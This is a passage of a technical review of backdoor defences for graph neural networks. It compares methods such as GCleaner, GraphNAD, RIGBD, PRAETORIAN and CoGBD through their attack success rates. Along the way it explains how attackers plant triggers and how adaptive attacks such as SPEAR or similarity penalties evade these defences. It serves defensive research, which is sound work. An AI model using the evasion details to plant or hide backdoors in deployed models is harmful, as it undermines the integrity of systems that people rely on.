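Surprisingly few graphs suffice. If twenty AIDS graphs have the same class proportions as the dataset, only four lie outside the target class, and only those four can show whether the recovered trigger changes a prediction. Seventeen Fingerprint graphs would include about one from the smallest class.

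The defender's graphs come from the test set, which holds 20 percent of the data, so at the 10 percent level the defender has half of the test set. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they removed those graphs before measuring accuracy and ASR. If they did not, the results with more data were partly measured on graphs used to repair the model.

In the harder setting, where no data from the original task is available, they repaired the AIDS models with graphs from either NCI1, another molecule dataset, or COLLAB, a dataset of collaboration networks. They chose these datasets because the number of node features matched that of AIDS.

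| Clean data used | Average ASR (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 4.9 | 95.4 |
| NCI1 | 10.5 | 90.8 |
| COLLAB | 11.1 | 89.6 |

The ASR stayed around 10 percent (9 to 13 percent across the attacks), and accuracy fell by about 5 points more than with AIDS graphs. Collaboration networks were almost as useful as molecules, although they are far larger and unrelated to chemistry. This suggests that the inputs used to probe the model during the search mainly need to be varied and don't have to be realistic.

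The paper does not explain how the teacher was fine-tuned on COLLAB. Equation 9 needs no class labels, but fine-tuning the teacher does, and COLLAB's labels, which are researchers' branches of physics, are not meaningful for a model that classifies molecules.

### An attacker who expects the search

To test GCleaner against an attacker who knows how it searches, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained backdoored models on the AIDS dataset with an added penalty that makes the embeddings of triggered graphs less similar to one another. As they increased the penalty, the attack could no longer achieve both a high ASR and good clean accuracy. They explain that pushing triggered graphs apart also pushes them away from the target class.

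However, they concede that the search then finds an adversarial perturbation instead of the backdoor. This pattern makes the outputs similar for other reasons, so unlearning it makes the model somewhat more robust but cannot remove the backdoor completely. The protection in this case comes from the burden on the attacker, not from the recovered trigger.

That loss of accuracy may not deter every attacker. A similar attack on FeatureRE also lowered accuracy, but a user without a clean model for comparison might not notice the drop. GCleaner's test also covers only one dataset and one way of evading the search.

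Attacks that were not designed to evade GCleaner could also cause difficulty. The multi-target attack in *BadImplant* kept a high ASR on five datasets after fine-pruning with 5 to 10 percent of clean data, although the pruning noticeably reduced accuracy.

### Removal without a recovered trigger

A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor may not need to recover a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious alternative, but it works slowly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared it with basic distillation, in which the backdoored model learns to match a fine-tuned teacher on clean graphs. In these experiments with GTA on PROTEINS, the ASR started at about 94 percent. The table gives the ASR in percent after fine-tuning, followed by the ASR after basic distillation.

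| Clean data | Graph convolutional network | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 84.4 / 72.5 | 86.0 / 79.5 | 42.5 / 41.1 |
| 10 percent | 79.7 / 69.6 | 63.3 / 52.0 | 35.8 / 30.9 |
| 15 percent | 72.1 / 47.7 | 58.4 / 31.6 | 27.3 / 23.4 |
| 20 percent | 63.4 / 59.2 | 38.9 / 23.5 | 22.9 / 21.0 |

Distillation gave a lower attack success rate than fine-tuning in every case, but the rate was still too high because the teacher and the backdoored model behave almost identically on clean graphs, so the student has little to learn from.

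GraphNAD, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, tries to magnify the small differences inside the two models. At each layer, it gives node n an attention score

a_n = (d_n / d_max) Σ_i |z_n,i|^p

where d_n is the node's degree, d_max is the largest degree in the graph and z_n,i is the node's value for feature i at that layer. With p = 2, values of 1 and −2 add up to 5, and a node with half the largest degree has a score of 2.5. Raising the values to a power makes large ones stand out, and p = 2 gave the best results on most datasets.

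The method scales each layer's scores to a common length and trains the student to match the teacher's scores. Another part of the loss compares how the two models' representations change from layer to layer, which extracts more information from the same few graphs. A cross-entropy loss on the clean labels preserves accuracy.

With 3 percent of clean data, GraphNAD brought the ASR below 5 percent in all twelve combinations of four datasets and three attacks. For GTA on PROTEINS with a GIN model, it cut the ASR to 1.49 percent, whereas fine-tuning the same kind of model with 20 percent of clean data left it at 22.86 percent. GraphNAD also had higher clean accuracy, at 72.61 percent against 69.88 percent. The comparison is fair because the dataset, attack and architecture match, and GraphNAD did better despite having much less clean data.

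Its ablation also supports this. With only the cross-entropy loss, which amounts to fine-tuning, the ASR was 38.66 percent. Adding attention-score matching reduced it to 3.61 percent, and the full method reduced it to 0.62 percent.

Comparing GraphNAD with GCleaner is harder, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not include GCleaner among their baselines. The two papers also report different ASR and accuracy before treatment for most of their backdoored models. These figures match in only two cases, both on COLLAB. Both methods used 3 percent of clean data and, by default, a GIN model. The table gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy, in percent.

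| Attack on COLLAB | Before | GCleaner | GraphNAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 77.49 / 79.52 | 2.46 / 79.14 | 0.74 / 75.14 |
| Motif | 81.46 / 79.71 | 4.93 / 77.84 | 0.49 / 74.00 |

GraphNAD removed slightly more of the backdoor, and GCleaner kept about 4 points more accuracy. COLLAB's test set has 1,000 graphs, so the accuracy gap is about 40 graphs. The ASR gap is about 15 graphs for the random subgraph and 38 for the motif. These results don't clearly favor either method, but they show that a defender can reach a very low ASR without recovering a trigger.

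When GraphNAD repaired AIDS models with other public molecule datasets, the ASR was 18 percent in one case and below 9 percent in the other five, but accuracy dropped to between 81 and 82 percent in three of those five. As in GCleaner's ablation, low ASR with reduced accuracy suggests that the model avoids the target class. GraphNAD was also designed for models with three layers, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models with fewer.

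The GraphNAD paper tested an attacker who trains GTA's triggers to keep the model's attention close to a clean model's. GraphNAD still brought the attack success rate below 8 percent on all four datasets. The paper calls the accuracy losses minimal, but accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB.

Related work supports the idea that the internal layers can replace a recovered trigger. *GDetox* (Sui, Zhang and colleagues) repairs graph encoders trained without labels. It strengthens the teacher by training it on perturbed graphs, then aligns the attention of teacher and student. With 5 percent of clean data, it brought the ASR below 4 percent on eight datasets. Distilling only the logits left the ASR 35 to 46 points higher than the full method did on four node-classification datasets.

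GCleaner also distils logits, yet it works, probably because its trigger term trains the student to ignore the trigger, which clean graphs alone cannot do. If so, recovery is necessary for GCleaner's kind of repair but not for repair in general. The comparison is only suggestive, because the encoders differ from GCleaner's classifiers. Running GCleaner's unlearning with an arbitrary subgraph in place of the recovered trigger would test this directly.

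It is less clear why attention alignment works so well, since a student that copies a backdoored teacher might be expected to inherit the backdoor. In one experiment on the citation network Cora, the teacher in *GDetox* still had an ASR of 60 percent, while the student that learned from it had 0.4 percent. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design triggers whose attention patterns resemble those of ordinary graphs.

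Recovering a trigger still has a practical advantage, because the defender can use it to test a repair. After a repair by GraphNAD, a defender without the planted trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which is a poor indicator of whether the backdoor remains. With a recovered trigger, the defender can measure that trigger's ASR before and after the repair. This check can overstate the repair's success, as it did for the pruned Trojan Square model, where the planted trigger still worked. A stricter check is to run the search again on the repaired model. If the search finds another pattern that sends most graphs to the same class, the defender can unlearn that one too, although some such patterns will be natural triggers that a clean model would also have.

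## Finding triggers in poisoned graphs instead of in the model

If an attacker has poisoned the data used to train a GNN, the trigger is somewhere in that data, usually in many copies. A defender who trains on the data therefore only has to locate the trigger, whereas one who downloads a finished model has to construct its edges or features.

Searching a poisoned graph for the trigger is a much smaller task than recovering it from the model. A fifteen-node trigger on COLLAB has about 4 × 10³¹ possible topologies. By contrast, an attacker who attaches three-node triggers to ten nodes of the citation network Cora adds 30 nodes to a training graph of about 2,200, so a defender can score every node and examine those that score highest.

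| What the defender has | Task | Evidence | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Locate the trigger | Copies of the trigger and the wrong labels that accompany them | Train a new model |
| A trained model and an input with the trigger | Locate the trigger in that input | Changes in the prediction after removing parts of the input | Reject the input or unlearn the trigger |
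| A trained model and clean graphs | Invert the trigger | Changes in the prediction after adding candidate patterns | Change the existing model |

ASRs in the top row are not comparable with those in the bottom row, where GCleaner belongs. The tasks usually differ too, since most methods that locate triggers are for node classification, but GCleaner's evaluation covers only graph classification. In node classification, the attacker attaches triggers to some labelled nodes (the victims) and changes their labels to the target class.

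### Explanations of single predictions

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that explainers such as GNNExplainer only sometimes return the trigger, though they should if it causes the prediction. In one backdoored molecule, the explanation contained only trigger nodes and included all six trigger edges. In a protein graph, it mixed the trigger with ordinary structure. In a graph of publication records, it included every trigger node and some ordinary ones, but missed most of the trigger's edges. Two other explainers were no more consistent.

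Downer and colleagues therefore settled for the easier question of whether a training graph contains a trigger. They compute seven metrics for each graph, six of them from GNNExplainer's output.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability when the model receives only the explanatory subgraph |
| Explainability score | How much more the output depends on the explanatory subgraph than on the rest |
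| Connectivity | How densely the explanation's nodes are connected in the original graph |
| Degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies in the whole graph |
| Subgraph degree variance | The same within the explanation |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls most steeply |
| Curvature | How far the loss has fallen by then |

The explainability score comes from the 2022 paper on defending GNNs by explainability. Suppose a model gives a triggered graph a target-class probability of 0.95, the explanatory subgraph alone 0.97, and the rest of the graph alone 0.20. Removing the subgraph changes the probability by 0.75 and keeping only the subgraph changes it by 0.02, so the score is the difference, 0.73. This example is simplified, and the actual method compares whole probability vectors with the label. In a clean graph, the evidence is usually more spread out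 and the score is lower.

The defender also needs about 50 clean graphs, though 20 gave similar results. A metric counts as suspicious if it passes the upper or lower quartile of its values on those graphs. The rule flags a graph with enough suspicious metrics. Each metric is therefore suspicious in about a quarter of clean graphs. If the metrics were independent, 56 percent of clean graphs would have at least two suspicious metrics.

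Downer and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged graphs that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered graphs that the rule flags). F1 depends on how many graphs contain triggers, so the scores should be compared with a baseline. The paper gives a poisoning rate of 20 percent, but its accuracy figures suggest a much higher share in the evaluation. When the rule requires all seven metrics, it flags almost nothing, so its accuracy is close to the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 53 percent for the random subgraph attack and 13 percent for a clean-label attack, which puts triggers only in graphs that already belong to the target class. The second figure suggests that about 87 percent of graphs contained a trigger, and at that share, flagging every graph gives an F1 score of 0.93.

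| Attack | Best average F1 | Approximate F1 from flagging every graph |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Random subgraph on the least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| TRAP (edge changes fitted to each graph) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Motif | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Designed to evade GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Clean-label | 0.83 | 0.93 |

By this estimate, the metrics help against random subgraphs, including those on unimportant nodes, and help somewhat when the attacker chooses edges that GNNExplainer is likely to miss. They add almost nothing against motifs, and the rule does worse against clean-label attacks than flagging everything would.

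In *DMGNN*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) return to locating the trigger itself, this time for node classification. They use counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to an input that alter the model's prediction. If the prediction for a victim node depends on a trigger, removing the trigger should be such a change.

To find these changes, DMGNN switches edges on and off at random and trains a network to undo the noise. One term of the loss is −log(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model still gives the reconstructed graph its original label. This term falls from 2.3 to 0.2 as P falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Another term keeps the reconstruction close to the original graph, so the few remaining differences are candidates for the trigger.

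Small changes can flip a clean model's predictions too, so a counterfactual alone is weak evidence of a trigger. To identify the target class, DMGNN checks whether a change that moves one sample into a class also moves samples from other classes into it. A trigger should do this consistently, but a class's ordinary features often will not. The expected transferability test for images uses the same idea, and triggers that really differ from node to node could defeat both.

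One sample can have several counterfactual explanations. DMGNN therefore generates more candidates for the target class, starting from random graphs, until the model's confidence in that class reaches 90 percent. It then deletes the candidate whose removal makes the model most confident in another class. Across four datasets and three attacks (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA), the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86–96 percent to 0.5–2.5 percent, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. Without the counterfactual part of the loss, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arXiv was still 72 percent.

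### Predictions that change when edges disappear

A victim's prediction depends heavily on the edge that connects it to the trigger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, use this dependence to find victims. Their method, RIGBD, trains a model on the poisoned graph, removes each edge with probability β and records how the predictions change. After K such runs, node i has the score

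s(i) = Σ_k KL(p_i, p_i^k)

where p_i is the original prediction, p_i^k is the prediction in run k, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If losing the trigger lowers a victim's target-class probability from 0.95 to 0.05 in a two-class model, that run adds 2.65 to the score. A clean node whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.8 gets only 0.04.

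The simpler method of removing one edge at a time fails when two edges connect the trigger to the victim, because the remaining edge still carries the signal. With the default β of 0.5, each random run has a one-in-four chance of removing both edges, so this happens in five of the default 20 runs on average.

Randomly removing edges could also make clean nodes look unstable, because in an ordinary graph convolutional network a node's own features gain weight when it loses neighbours. RIGBD therefore leaves out the node's own features when computing the scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the features, removing edges then does not change a layer's expected output for clean nodes.

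RIGBD takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the suspected target class. It then goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as victims. On OGB-arXiv, it found 85 to 96 percent of the victims, and 90 to 96 percent of the nodes it selected were real victims.

Deleting the triggers from the training data is not always enough, because DPGBA's triggers resemble the surroundings of ordinary target-class nodes and even a clean model can respond to them. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a model on Cora without any triggers, DPGBA's ASR was 34.7 percent, while random guessing among the seven classes would give 14.3 percent. RIGBD therefore trains the new model to have low confidence in the target class on the suspected victims, and trains it normally on the other nodes.

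This training can work even when the detector misses most victims. With β = 0.1 and only two runs, RIGBD found 17.4 percent of the victims on OGB-arXiv. Removing their triggers and training normally left an ASR of about 80 percent, whereas training against the target class reduced it to 1.86 percent. The victims it found probably had the strongest triggers, and the other triggers were similar enough for the training to work against them too.

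The finding also makes DMGNN's results harder to interpret. Sui, Zhu and colleagues delete triggers without training against them, yet report an ASR of 1.4 percent for DPGBA on Cora, far below the clean model's 34.7 percent. Differences in architecture and attack settings may explain some of the gap. If DMGNN also deletes triggers from the test nodes, that would explain the rest, but the repaired model would then not be safe by itself.

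RIGBD's results vary greatly between papers. Sui, Zhu and colleagues used it as a baseline, as did *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives DPGBA's ASR, in percent, after RIGBD.

| Reported by | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sui, Zhu and colleagues | 12.3 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
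| Pan and colleagues | 12.40 | 1.61 | 9.81 | 0.02 |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 75.48 | 95.88 | 85.66 | 61.48 |

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes its high ASRs to weaker attacks, which leave RIGBD less to detect. With UGBA, reducing the number of victims from 40 to 10 and lowering a similarity threshold raised the ASR after RIGBD from 0.44 to 92.44 percent. But its experiments on Flickr and OGB-arXiv used as many victims as the original experiments. On OGB-arXiv, three edges connected each DPGBA trigger to its victim. A run with β = 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight, which weakens the signal, though this still happens two or three times in 20 runs on average. The remaining disagreement probably comes from other attack settings, so a near-zero ASR in one paper is weak evidence of how RIGBD would do against a slightly different attack.

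### Nodes that are too predictable or too influential

A trigger can overcome the evidence for a node's true class through the combined influence of several nodes or through one very influential node. PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, scores each case separately.

The internal-correlation score measures how well a node's features can be predicted from its surroundings. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, learns to fill in features that the defender has hidden. Because the poisoned graph contains many similar triggers, the autoencoder learns them well. The score is 1/(1 − c)³, where c is the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed features. A node with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1,000 and one with 0.5 scores 8.

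The external-influence score measures how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when the defender hides that node's features. Neither score is enough on its own, as the attack success rate after treatment on OGB-arXiv shows.

| Attack | Internal correlation only (%) | External influence only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 95.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DPGBA | 0.02 | 92.65 | 0.00 |

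In the GTA attack, typically only one trigger node affects each victim. This leaves little internal pattern to learn, but hiding that node changes the prediction. DPGBA's trigger nodes are all connected to one another, so when one is hidden, the others keep the trigger working.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and spreads them along the edges, so that victims receive high scores from the trigger nodes attached to them. It then ranks the labelled nodes by score and finds the largest gap between consecutive scores in the top tenth. If those scores were 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 8.4, 8.0, 2.1 and 1.9, it would select the five nodes above the gap. It continues only if at least five selected nodes share a label, which becomes the suspected target class. It then searches around these victims for nodes that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring victim, and treats those nodes as the trigger.

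Across four datasets and four attacks, PRAETORIAN found 91 percent of the trigger nodes, and nearly 99 percent of the nodes it flagged were triggers. The average ASR fell from 85 to 0.55 percent. In a separate test, removing the flagged nodes and retraining in the usual way left an average ASR of 66 percent. As with RIGBD, most of the protection came from training the new model against the association between the trigger and the target class.

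Unlike GCleaner's evaluation, PRAETORIAN's includes graphs without any attack as a control. On these, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr and an average of 2.2 on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arXiv, which has 169,343 nodes. Requiring at least five victims with the same label helps prevent false alarms but lets very small attacks through. Raising the minimum to eleven on Cora, where some attacks had only ten victims, increased the average ASR after treatment to 46 percent.

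An attacker can weaken both scores by using a single trigger node and choosing victims that already belong to the target class. In the hardest of these tests, PRAETORIAN found only 26 percent of the trigger nodes, and the ASR fell from 53.7 to 18.1 percent. Attackers could also keep the ASR above 80 percent on Cora by adding many trigger nodes with noisy features, but this makes the change to the graph much easier to notice.

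### Triggers that leave the edges alone

All these defences for node classification assume that the attacker has attached something to the victim. The SPEAR attack instead changes about 2 percent of the victim's own features and leaves every edge in place, so removing edges cannot remove the trigger. In May 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that SPEAR's ASR after RIGBD was between 62 and 100 percent on four datasets. Two other defences, which remove edges between dissimilar nodes or isolate outliers, left the ASR between 73 and 100 percent.

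Pan and colleagues propose a measure that covers both kinds of attack, feature-based homophily. It is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

H(v) = sim(x_v, AGGR{x_u : u is a neighbour of v})

Suppose a node has features (1, 0) and its neighbours have (1, 0) and (1, 1). The neighbours' mean is (1, 0.5), and its cosine similarity to the node is 0.89. If a trigger changes the node's features to (1, 3), the similarity drops to 0.71. Attaching an unusual neighbour can also lower the similarity by changing the mean.

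The paper presents a theorem that every effective backdoor attack lowers the average homophily of its victims. Its measurements are better evidence for this than the proof, which assumes most of the conclusion. For feature attacks, the proof assumes that pushing a victim's features towards the target class moves them away from its neighbours' features on average. For subgraph attacks, it directly assumes that homophily falls.

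| Dataset | Homophily of clean nodes | Homophily of SPEAR's victims | ASR after RIGBD (%) | ASR after CoGBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.176 | 0.121 | 62.28 | 0.00 |
| PubMed | 0.264 | 0.089 | 89.95 | 7.27 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.310 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.814 | 0.085 | 96.61 | 0.00 |

The difference is dramatic on OGB-arXiv but negligible on Flickr. Averages also hide how much the two groups overlap.

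CoGBD, the defence that Pan and colleagues built on this idea, does not rely on homophily alone. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each node's features x and its neighbours' combined features m. With x̂ and m̂ for the reconstructions, a node's error is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

The last term corresponds to homophily, because it compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. It mattered more for subgraph triggers than for the feature triggers that motivated the work. On OGB-arXiv, removing it left SPEAR's ASR at zero but raised DPGBA's from 0.06 to 79 percent. The other terms presumably also help explain the good result on Flickr.

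CoGBD treats the 3 percent of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. On OGB-arXiv it flags about 4,000 training nodes, but SPEAR attacks 565, so at least 86 percent of the flagged nodes are clean. CoGBD limits the harm from these false positives by weighting nodes according to their errors when it trains the new model. The printed formula for these weights has a reversed sign, which would make the most abnormal nodes seem least suspicious. The experiments presumably used the intended formula, since accuracy stayed close to that of an undefended model.

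CoGBD flags large reconstruction errors and PRAETORIAN flags small ones, yet both detect DPGBA. These results can be consistent because a trigger node can be very different from the victim it is attached to and still be easy to predict, if the attacker attaches nearly the same trigger every time. Liu and colleagues found that almost all of DPGBA's trigger nodes on Cora had the same features.

### What carries over to a search of the model

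A defender with only a model and clean graphs cannot use these detectors directly, because the graphs contain no trigger to find. RIGBD would still treat the most unstable node's label as the target class, and CoGBD would still flag 3 percent of the nodes. PRAETORIAN's autoencoder would have no repeated triggers to learn from. The defender also cannot train a replacement model without suitable training data.

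Once a search such as GCleaner's has returned a candidate, however, the defender can insert it into clean graphs and apply the influence tests there. A useful test would be to hide the features of all the inserted nodes at once. If the original prediction returns, the candidate itself was pushing the model towards the target, because hiding the features of a candidate that works only by deleting evidence for the correct class would not restore that evidence. A natural trigger would also pass this test. Hiding the nodes one at a time would be less reliable, as DPGBA shows.

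Triggers that change only features need a separate search that leaves all nodes and edges unchanged. SPEAR chooses which features to change by their importance across the whole graph. If this leads it to change the same features in every victim, a mask over the feature columns could recover them, much as Neural Cleanse uses a mask over pixels. This search would not have to work out where to place the trigger or deal with edges that are either present or absent. It would not work for the attack by Xu, Xue and Picek, which chooses different features for each node.

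Extending GCleaner to node classification would mean attaching candidate nodes to clean ones and looking for a pattern that makes their embeddings similar. Natural triggers would be a serious problem, since Zang and colleagues found them easily in clean node classifiers. The search would need a control like the one in PRAETORIAN's evaluation, which runs the same procedure on clean models.

A defender who deploys a downloaded model may also receive the real trigger when the attacker tries to exploit the backdoor. RIGBD's instability score requires only a model and an input, so the defender could compute it for incoming data and flag inputs that exceed a threshold set using clean graphs. A flagged input would contain the planted trigger, which the defender could compare with the recovered one or use directly for unlearning.
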